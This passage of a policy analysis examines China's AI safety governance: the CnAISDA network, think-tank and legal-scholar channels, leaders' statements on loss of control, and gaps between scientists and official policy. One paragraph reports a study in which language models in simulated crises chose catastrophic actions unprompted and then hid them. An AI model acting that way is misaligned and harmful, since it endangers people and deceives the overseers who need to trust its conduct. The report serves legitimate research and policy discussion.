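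CICIR had been much harsher about the United States seven months earlier. Li Yan, who directs its institute on technology and cybersecurity, accused Washington of waging a "tech war" and of using ideologically slanted AI models to influence opinion abroad. She also warned that people might lose control of self-learning systems, and that technological uncertainty could lead the great powers to misjudge each other, according to Concordia AI. The tone towards Washington had softened by the summit, but the warning about loss of control was the same, so it seems less likely to have been written for the occasion.

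### Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance

The Fudan centre is part of a public university and can take a freer tone than a ministry institute. Foreign counterparts can learn from it how developing countries see Chinese diplomacy on AI and which terms Chinese scholars consider unacceptable.

Yao Xu, the centre's secretary-general, and his colleagues argue in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a report for WAIC, that governments have moved from preventing risk towards promoting development. They point out that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and that the summits in Paris and India gave safety less attention. They want countries to seek common ground on development and draw clear red lines on security. But the report's summary devotes far more space to computing power, training and affordable models for poorer countries than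 to what those red lines should be.

Another July 2026 report from the centre, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, deals with more distant risks. It is about how risks and ethics change in an age of superintelligence. Its advisers include scholars from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and an expert from a national electronics standards institute.

In May 2026, Cai Cuihong, the centre's deputy director, set out conditions for cooperation with the United States. She was willing to exchange incident reports, testing methods and deepfake-detection techniques if both sides contributed, and she included loss of control among the suitable subjects. But according to the newsletter, she said China would not accept "being folded passively" into a system of risk assessment or compliance that the United States alone had defined. She also opposed using AI security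 as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. An American proposal for common tests of dangerous models would probably meet both objections.

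## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Many countries have an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI, or represents its country in talks about the risks. Foreign governments that want to compare testing methods can often go to these institutes. China's counterpart is CnAISDA, a network of eight existing institutions. It made its debut in Paris in February 2025. It mainly represents China abroad and shows little sign of testing models itself.

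The most detailed account of CnAISDA is still the June 2025 study by Singer and colleagues, who combined interviews with a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The interviews are valuable because CnAISDA publishes little, but readers cannot check them, and any interviewee who had helped build the network had reason to describe it favourably.

### From Seoul to Paris

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their safety institutes. China attended the summit but did not join the agreement. That November the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten founding members, including the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. China was not a member, but a few Chinese experts attended some of the meeting's sessions.

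DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records three guesses observers made privately about China's absence. Chinese agencies may have been slow to agree on an unfamiliar kind of body, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not establish which was right, but thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

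While groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to fill the gap, several signs suggested that a national institute was coming, but months passed without an announcement. A website for CnAISDA appeared shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit. It was only in English, many of its links did not work, and it named ten experts but no director. The summit's official list of side events called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". DigiChina also found an older website, archived since September 2024, with the same Chinese name but a different English name. It named no people or organisations, so it is unclear who ran it.

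On 11 February 2025, Xue Lan chaired the launch, which his institute organised with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. According to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), he said CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world, and presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. More than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online.

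Safety was only part of the programme, and the organisers' stated aims were mostly about sharing AI's benefits among countries. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory of the industry ministry, talked about AI in farming, industry and hospitals. Max Tegmark wanted powerful AI systems to pass strict safety tests before use, as drugs and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation said addressing extreme risks such as loss of control depended more on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology than on the United Nations. Beijing, by contrast, prefers to work through the UN.

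Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, attended the main summit as Xi's special representative. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed CnAISDA, although Chinese state media covered it widely.

The July 2026 version of MIRI's memo on Chinese AI governance gave a later founding date, June 2025. The memo cites the study by Singer and colleagues, which came out that month, so MIRI probably confused the two dates. By October, MIRI had changed the founding date to February.

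### Members without a headquarters

Concordia AI sorts the founding members into three types:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- State-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Government think tanks: CAICT and CCID

In a note added to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest point out that their 2024 survey of possible Chinese partners had already described most of these institutions. Neither Beijing-AISI nor a similarly named Shanghai group that launched in July 2024 is a member of CnAISDA. But Zeng Yi is one of CnAISDA's leaders, and his main employer, the Institute of Automation, is a member.

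CnAISDA's members also include no regulators or commercial AI companies. Through CnAISDA, a foreign institute can therefore meet people who advise regulators and test models, but none of them can change rules or grant access to a company's unreleased models.

Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it had little connection to AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for several industry associations, or represent industry's interests beside the safety researchers.

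At launch, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same three researchers wrote for AI Frontiers after the July 2025 WAIC, reported that CnAISDA still had none of these and had no website in Chinese.

The British institute, by comparison, started with an annual budget of £50 million and has had more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and studies safety cases. The American institute was also a new government body that tested models from domestic companies. It was in some trouble by the time CnAISDA appeared, because its founding director had resigned soon after Trump took office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its core functions.

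CnAISDA has more in common with the newer institutes in Canada, France and India, which also divide the work among existing organisations. But when France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA took up the catastrophic risks that had been the first institutes' main concern.

A network is cheap and quick to set up, and it imposes no new duties on Chinese developers. But it would complicate a joint test with a foreign institute. CnAISDA has no testers to assign, so a member would have to provide the people and computers from its own budget. The foreign institute would also have to work out whether that member was acting for China or only for itself.

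### The six proposals

At the launch CnAISDA circulated a document on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. It makes six proposals:

1. A global framework would have the UN at its centre and an active role for safety institutes. The world should know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
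2. Countries would work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. Scientists and governments would reach a shared view of the main dangers and of where the red lines lie. They would also set thresholds that give early warning of AI systems that might cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. Governments would spend more on safety research.
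4. Research institutions, companies and governments would share information on standards, regulation and technical work.
5. International research networks and expert panels would identify and assess risks, and countries would exchange safety tools.
6. Leading AI countries would help others with infrastructure, testing platforms and policy.

The first proposal is more demanding than its diplomatic wording suggests. Some of the most advanced systems are unreleased models inside companies, so developers would have to disclose them. Curbing the spread of dangerous models would be hardest for companies that publish their weights, as many Chinese companies do. The members do not say who would be responsible for this. That same week, Fu Ying defended open models in Paris as safer than closed ones.

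Early-warning thresholds would be useful because governments could agree on them before anyone built the system in question. The document does not specify which capabilities to measure or what levels should cause alarm. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines, published five months later, are an attempt to provide both.

The Chinese text of this proposal is weaker. It calls for early warning about systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks but does not mention thresholds, so a government could satisfy it by issuing a warning whenever it saw fit. The Chinese text of the fifth proposal is stronger, because its expert panels would carry out testing, while those in the English text would only identify and assess risks. Since each version is stronger in one place, the differences seem more likely to come from loose translation than from a plan to tell foreign and Chinese readers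 different things.

All six proposals are addressed to governments, scientists and the international community in general. None assigns a task to CnAISDA or sets a deadline.

### Safety first in English, development first in Chinese

The English name is China AI Safety and Development Association. The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues think the different order may be deliberate, emphasising safety to foreigners and development to a domestic audience.

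Balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi's central themes, as DigiChina points out, and the 2023 regulation on generative AI calls for equal emphasis on the two. A new organisation with government support would naturally keep the usual order in its Chinese name. The English name departs from that order, and the obvious reason is that CnAISDA wanted other countries to recognise it as the equivalent of their own safety institutes.

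If there was a strategy behind the order of "safety" and "development", some of the people closest to CnAISDA did not follow it carefully. Xue's institute put development first in the headline of its English report on the launch but safety first in the last paragraph. Zeng's slide at the UN the previous September had also put development first, although he was speaking to an international audience.

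The translation "Association" is stranger, because the Chinese word, *wangluo*, means "network", and Fu used "Network" in her article. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China did not belong to.

### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's first major public activity after its launch was the three-hour session on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. Huo Fupeng of the NDRC said there that several institutions had set up the network "with the support of the government". Concordia AI considers this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement also fits what Sheehan was told about the NDRC's role, though Huo did not say that his agency supervises the network.

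At the same session, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Panels with foreign experts discussed how countries could verify each other's claims about AI and what might go wrong when many AI agents interact. According to AI Frontiers, many people in the audience had probably not met these ideas before, so CnAISDA may have had some influence in China just by putting foreign scientists in front of Chinese audiences.

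The session's most concrete product was an expanded set of company safety commitments. Concordia AI reports that five companies, including ZTE and the phone maker Honor, joined the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek. But AI Frontiers writes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI relied on a new website run by CAICT and its industry alliance, and they may have carried over the original signatories without asking them to endorse the new text.

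At WAIC in July 2026, CnAISDA held its closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is.

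The guests also discussed the role of AI safety research institutions, so some of them may have worked for foreign institutes. Tsinghua University's account does not identify any and mentions no joint test or agreement. The known technical contacts are between foreign institutes and individual Chinese organisations. Singer and colleagues mention that Singapore had worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and that the British institute had approached Chinese organisations before.

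The members also still do much of their work under their own names. On the day of the closed-door evening, Xue's institute held a public forum on AI governance at the same conference, co-organised with an industry association and a UN University programme. The forum drew more than 300 people in person and over 150,000 views online, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Tsinghua's scholars seem to use the CnAISDA label when the subject is frontier safety and the guests are foreign officials.

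Testing has also remained with CnAISDA's members. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its own assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Xu Wei, a Tsinghua computer scientist whom CnAISDA lists among its leaders, co-wrote a March 2025 study of how 12 language models behave in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. In 14,400 runs, many models chose catastrophic actions without being told to and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. The scenarios were built to force hard choices, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the study does show that people in the network can do the kind of research the British institute does.

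After the 2026 meeting, CnAISDA said it would continue to advance research on evaluation and promote safety standards, a broader description of its work than Xue gave in Paris. Its leaders gain more influence through standards work at another body, TC260. Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. Both appear on CnAISDA's website.

CnAISDA has no announced role in the US-China talks. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026) summarised the terms in November, and they name no institute on the Chinese side. Some of CnAISDA's people could still advise the negotiators privately. BAAI is on the American trade blacklist, which would complicate any technical work with the whole network. The listing allows conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage contact because the limits are unclear for a technical subject such as AI.

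### Why the government supports it

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions of AI, and DigiChina similarly saw a continued wish for "a seat at the international AI safety table". The launch fits this explanation well, since CnAISDA first appeared abroad, in English, about three months after other countries' institutes had met without a Chinese member. A government that mainly wanted protection from dangerous AI would more likely have started by giving it money, testers and access to Chinese companies' models.

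There is separate evidence that Chinese leaders take the risks seriously. In the month of the launch, the government added AI safety to the risks officials must monitor under the national emergency plan, and Xi discussed it at a Politburo session on public security. At another session that April, the Politburo spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for technical monitoring, warnings and emergency response. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted by MIRI.

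But these statements don't explain CnAISDA well, because the government has mostly acted on them through other bodies. TC260 writes the safety frameworks, and in November 2026 an NDRC official said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of a model. Leaders may also be worried about AI without seeing the danger as the scientists do. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

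The wish for a seat also does not explain why CnAISDA's launch document mentions existential risks to humanity. France and India had just announced safety institutes without mentioning loss of control, and China could easily have done the same at a summit devoted mostly to AI's benefits. The most likely reason is that scientists such as Yao, Xue and Zeng, who had warned of these risks for years, influenced the text. Officials could support the network for diplomatic reasons while the scientists used it to pursue their own concerns.

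In July 2026 Beijing launched a much larger diplomatic body than CnAISDA, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). CnAISDA may therefore matter less for China's general standing in AI governance than it did in 2025. It could still be useful for contact with governments that run their own testing institutes, but those institutes will want a partner that can test models with them, and CnAISDA would need staff and money to do that.

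## How expert advice reaches Chinese policy

CnAISDA advises the government as well as representing China abroad, according to Singer and colleagues. Its best-known members had been advising officials for years before it was founded. Singer and colleagues call them policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who use their expertise and connections to turn an idea into policy. Outsiders can often find out which officials such a person has access to and can read the official text that eventually appears, but what happens in between is mostly secret. Observers can therefore easily credit a well-connected scientist with official wording just because it resembles something the scientist once said.

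### The main channels

Ministries appoint committees of scholars to write or review policy texts. Xue Lan chaired the science ministry's national AI governance committee when it issued the ethical norms of 2021. Scholars on such a committee can shape the wording, and the ministry can try out an idea without binding any company. But the committee's influence depends on its ministry, and the science ministry has had less to do with regulation since 2023. Xue is also an outside adviser to the State Council, which brings him closer to the people who approve regulations, but his advice there is not public.

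Universities and think tanks also send leaders short confidential reports. A leader who finds one useful may write an instruction on it, and officials then have to respond. These reports rarely become public, but articles by similar authors give some idea of what they might contain. In March 2025, researchers at the science ministry's think tank published an article on how people could use AI to design toxins or help a pathogen spread. They recommended a list of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and a register of the institutions and people working on them. According to AI Safety in China, one of the researchers, Xu Ye, had helped draft several five-year plans and the 2017 AI plan. Xu may also help draft the next plan, and so could influence it directly.

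The Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, holds study sessions at which an outside expert lectures and Xi speaks. The public usually sees only a summary of Xi's remarks. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first session on AI since 2018. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision and computing hardware. He had not signed any of the IDAIS statements and has rarely discussed large models in public.

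Party newspapers and journals are the most visible channel. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, published an essay in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by *People's Daily*. Lu, who had taken part in Track II talks with American think tanks, argued that national security planning should cover existential risks from AI. He divided the dangers into technical defects, misuse and society's failure to respond, much as the *International AI Safety Report* does. He also wanted an institution to coordinate safety work, and mentioned the American AI safety institute as a possible model. CnAISDA appeared six days later, too soon for the essay to have prompted it.

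Officials write for these journals too. Ten days before the Politburo session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in a passage on technological change, and he called for better assessment and prevention of its risks. Scholars learn from such essays which worries are acceptable to raise, so when a professor's article resembles a leader's speech, the professor may have followed the leadership. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowhig, 2026) also notes that *Guangming Daily*, which published Professor Zou Zugeng's article on law and cybersecurity before *Qiushi* reprinted it, is aimed particularly at academics, teachers and writers.

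### Four expert drafts of an AI law

Legal scholars have the most open channel, since they can publish a complete draft law for the government to use. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council quietly announced that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina reported in August 2023. That month, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) led by Zhou Hui released its first draft of such a law.

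The third CASS version, from March 2025, keeps a licensing system for high-risk uses and adds protection for whistleblowers, including those who report that someone has deliberately distorted a safety assessment. Xue, Yao and their co-authors had called for whistleblower protection in *Science* the year before. AI Safety in China likened the provision to proposed Californian legislation, so even the close match with the *Science* article doesn't show where the provision came from.

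Three other groups have published drafts:

- Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues elsewhere set out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. Their draft, which CSET translated as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, also lets companies train models on copyrighted work in most cases.
- A Nanjing University group released a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026, less than half the length of the two earlier drafts. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector to supply the detail. It would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance and restrict the state's own use of AI.
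- Four Zhejiang University and provincial legislative institutes published a draft in October 2026. According to Caixin, it deals with questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission. Scholars told Caixin that it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance and too many procedures before launch.

Only a fairly small part of this work concerns severe risk. The Nanjing draft comes closest to the subject when it classes AI as high-risk if its capacity to make automated decisions or spread rapidly might cause systemic harm.

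None of the four is an official draft. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has not published a text, according to Legal 500. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that a single law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology, and one said that conditions were "not ripe", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A month later the State Council said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (2026). By July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described an intention to speed up the work. Zhang's headline suggests that the pressure came partly from a growing number of court cases, which have little to do with loss of control over AI.

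Legislators added a short AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. It commits the state to supporting innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and *anquan* supervision, but gives companies no detailed duties. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's 2023 finding that Chinese regulators had preferred a series of targeted rules that reuse the same tools, such as an algorithm registry and a security self-assessment. Experts may therefore get further with ideas that fit an existing procedure than with ideas that need a new law.

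### From a scholars' clause to a ministry's rule

Ethics review appears in both a scholars' proposal and a government regulation, so it is a good way to judge what the expert drafts have achieved. In March 2025 the CASS group proposed that public bodies that research, provide or use AI set up ethics reviews. It also encouraged outside institutions to review the work of small companies that had no ethics committee.

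On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. These organisations may pay a service centre to do the ethics review, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Scholars had proposed much of this a year earlier, so the ministry appears to have taken their advice.

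CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the ministry's earlier draft of the regulation, cites China's law on scientific progress and a set of official opinions on the ethics of science as the legal basis. The opinions date from 2022, before the first CASS draft, so the scholars and the ministry were probably both extending the same policy.

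In the final version, the ministry also removed the phrase "where conditions permit" from the draft's requirement that institutions set up committees. The published accounts do not show who asked for the stricter wording, though an expert may well have argued for it during the consultation.

### What China's leaders said from 2024 to 2026

The leadership's language on AI risk became more specific over two years, though it still left most of the practical decisions to others.

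| Date and occasion | Key phrase | What it committed the state to |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, Third Plenum | "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" | Creating an oversight system, for risks it did not specify |
| April 2025, Politburo study session | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Faster work on laws and rules, and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
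| July 2026, Xi's speech at WAIC | "forestall loss of control" | The same systems, and continual improvement of measures against loss of control |

The plenum's sentence was broad enough for officials to add their own concerns. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Ng pointed out that study materials Xi co-edited called for forward-looking prevention. A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

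AI Safety in China found no earlier government use of the Politburo's phrase about AI. It also considered the monitoring, warning and response systems among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document so far. But the summary of the session did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence, so it is unclear what kind of system the Politburo had in mind.

Xi became blunter in 2026. In January he warned about future technologies at another study session. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes the change as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

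Nine days later Xi opened WAIC. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called AI a "trusted tool" and asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it always under human control. He added that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly measures against loss of control had to improve. He also encouraged open-source AI and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. He set no deadline and named no agency to do the work.

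In a forum published by DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The Chinese government had already raised such risks. In July 2023, according to MIRI, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that risks "beyond human control" must not occur and that people must be able to "press the stop button". Xi's mention in 2026 added his authority, which lower officials can cite when they propose a rule.

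Arcesati also doubted that Xi meant by "control" what safety researchers mean. In Chinese AI policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, used human control broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China nevertheless expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. By 10 September, China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to a headline in AI Safety in China.

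### Whether scientists caused the change

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues suggested that Xi's speech at the April study session was a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. They were cautious, and described the group as a minority in a policy community still focused on growth. Good evidence of such influence would be a leader using an idea or phrase soon after the scientists did, when no one else had used it and one of them was in a position to pass it on.

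Xi's demand to "ensure that AI is always under human control" is the closest match in wording, since the same words appear in the English translation of the 2021 norms from Xue's committee. The committee may well have helped make the phrase standard, but the government had also endorsed human control in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and promised "controllable" AI in 2017. By 2026 a speechwriter could have taken the phrase from any of several official texts.

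Another similarity in wording is misleading because Xi and the scientists were describing different things. AI Safety in China noted that the April 2025 summary was the first in which the Chinese government called AI a "global public good". A paper led by Xue had used almost the same term the previous July, and IDAIS used it in Venice. The scientists were referring to AI *safety*, while Xi applied the term to AI itself and went on to talk about sharing its benefits with poorer countries.

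The monitoring and warning systems are not evidence of the scientists' influence either. The 2017 plan already included an early-warning mechanism, and Ambassador Zhang had asked for risk warning and response in 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting. Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks resembles TC260's classes of inherent and derivative risks more closely than anything in the IDAIS statements. The Chinese word translated as "secondary" in Xi's speech can also mean "derivative". This suggests the standards committee, with its direct link to the internet regulator, may have had more effect on the text than the better-known international dialogues. Xi's speech contains none of the scientists' most distinctive ideas, such as red lines, thresholds for catastrophic risk or a ban on self-improving systems.

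The timing is also ambiguous. CnAISDA launched in February 2025, two months before the Politburo session, but Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had already warned at Davos in January that reckless competition over AI could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. DeepSeek released its reasoning model that month, and AI Safety in China suggested that its success might explain the Politburo's renewed interest.

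Progress by Chinese companies is the strongest rival explanation. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, an accident could start in a Chinese laboratory. Singer and colleagues write that leaders would probably find this more troublesome than a failure in a foreign product that most Chinese people cannot use. Lu also sees a commercial and diplomatic motive, because China needs to reassure foreign users of its models. She says it is still unclear whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

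Anthropic's Mythos model came too late to affect the statements of 2024 and 2025. Chinese security analysts were discussing it by May 2026, so it may have made Xi's advisers readier to include a warning in his speech that year. But a model that helps people attack networks mainly poses a risk of misuse, which Xi covered separately when he spoke of "abuses and malicious use". The spread of AI agents in China that spring is at least as likely to have prompted his words on loss of control. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) likewise gives domestic reasons for Xi's appearance as much weight as geopolitics.

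Diplomatic ambition explains much about Xi's speech. He used it to celebrate the new World AI Cooperation Organization and promise training for developing countries, and Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) treats it as a bid for leadership. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official gives a similar account of the earlier talks, saying that Beijing at first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder" but changed its approach once it saw that the world expected leadership from both powers and that talking had little downside.

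Diplomacy is a less convincing explanation for the loss-of-control sentence itself. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the English summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote for foreign readers, omits the sentence, although the full English text includes it. The ministry may have cut it to save space, since the summary keeps the line about human control. But officials who had added the warning mainly to impress foreigners would have had good reason to include it in the summary.

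Scientists probably helped make loss of control a respectable subject for officials, but better Chinese models and the spread of agents probably did more to make it urgent. The 2021 norms and the experts' seats on official committees support the first claim. Nothing public shows that a particular scientist persuaded Xi or the Politburo. An official draft of the AI law would be a better test of the scientists' influence than another speech, especially if it contained a specific measure such as red lines for self-improving systems, which the scientists have requested and the leadership has so far left out.

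## Where scientists and official policy agree and differ

Senior Chinese scientists have asked for red lines on self-improving AI, but the leadership has not adopted them. On most other issues scientists and officials are closer, and on a few they use the same words. Scientists also disagree among themselves, particularly about open models and whether anyone should slow down.

| Issue | What prominent scientists have signed or said | What the state has said or done |
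|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should have to show that people can stop a model | AI must always stay under human control, with no agreed test of whether it does |
| Binding red lines | Limits that an international body can verify | General support for red lines, but none for catastrophic risk in law |
| Slowing down or banning superintelligence | Divided between a ban on self-improving systems and "development is paramount" | No slowdown, but safeguards should keep up with capability |
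| Open-weight models | Divided between testing before release and openness as a safeguard | Promotes open release and warns of criminal misuse |
| US chip controls | Scholars who discuss them mostly object | Opposes them and lists them as an AI risk |
| Main venue for global rules | The UN, with China and the United States coordinating first | The UN, together with a new organisation in Shanghai |

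### Shared words and different demands

Scientists and officials can easily agree on "human control" because the phrase doesn't specify any measures. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi used it again around his September 2026 summit with Trump. In the IDAIS statements, scientists call for developers to prove that they can control a model, and to shut it down if they cannot. Officials may not have decided whether they want this. In ChinaTalk, Sheehan recalled asking people involved in TC260's 2025 safety framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control reflected. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

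Scientists and officials may also differ on terrorism. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin put biological misuse near the top of the London declaration. Sheehan thinks Chinese officials have long been more sceptical of this risk than Americans, perhaps because they think of terrorists as a domestic problem and of the United States as the main foreign threat. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, disagreed. He said China's leadership constantly plans for the worst case, and thought it was unconcerned because of its assumptions about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do. Test results from Chinese laboratories could change officials' minds if Gewirtz is right, but would matter less if officials simply do not expect foreign terrorists to attack China.

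The state's own messages on open models are mixed. The 2025 framework warned that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but the Carnegie Endowment found its proposed remedy, stronger assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, unsatisfying. In August 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a long article in the state newspaper Global Times, presented the open release of Kimi K3 as part of China's contribution to AI governance. Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

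Some Chinese companies became a little more careful that autumn. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in September and limits on cyber offence in Kimi in October. Staged release is close to what Yao and Zhang recommended in London. New Chinese export controls on AI also appeared in October, but the newsletter judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

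Chip controls produce the least disagreement within China. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing's difficulty is that Washington wants its cooperation on frontier safety while restricting the computing power that frontier work needs, and that it is unclear what such cooperation would look like. Scholars such as Cai Cuihong at Fudan have made similar objections. But Gewirtz pointed out that Chinese regulators have also restricted the supply, forbidding Chinese laboratories to buy some Nvidia chips because dependence on an American supplier would give Washington leverage. Beijing's complaint is therefore partly about who controls the supply, and an American offer to sell more chips would not fully answer it.

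### Two international appeals from 2025

Two appeals from the autumn of 2025 help show how far official policy is from binding limits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The October statement on superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

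Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu had already endorsed nearly all of the September appeal's requests in the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Shanghai. The October appeal goes further because it would ban AI systems above a certain level of ability, even if no one had seen them do anything dangerous. Zeng's position in a January 2026 interview with *People's Daily* is only partly consistent with that ban, since he was willing to slow development but seemed to expect it to continue under strict conditions. Xue's remark that AI must not reach the stage of improving itself without engineers is closer to a ban, although he proposed no law or treaty to enforce one.

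Beijing has publicly backed neither demand. It supports human control and a global framework, and in a speech at WAIC in July 2026 Xi called for faster work on measures against loss of control as AI advances. None of this requires the government to tell a company to stop. Enforcing a red line would, and the company might be a Chinese one about to overtake an American competitor.

### Political security and development come first

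Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began his 2026 essay on AI with political security, which in Party usage means above all the security of the Party's rule and of China's political system. He also wanted faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks, ABC News reported. If political security comes first, a chatbot that undermines the Party's version of history can be a serious security failure even when its developer fully controls it. The IDAIS scientists' starting concern is AI systems that their developers cannot control.

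The two concerns can share some procedures, since a ministry needs registration, tests and monitoring for both. But work on one also takes engineers' time away from the other. Sheehan said in ChinaTalk that Chinese developers' testing for frontier risks was nowhere near the American level. He attributed this partly to Chinese companies' many compliance duties, which leave them less inclined to add voluntary tests. American companies had faced little regulation and had put more effort into voluntary testing. China's stricter rules may therefore have reduced the kind of testing that its own scientists recommend.

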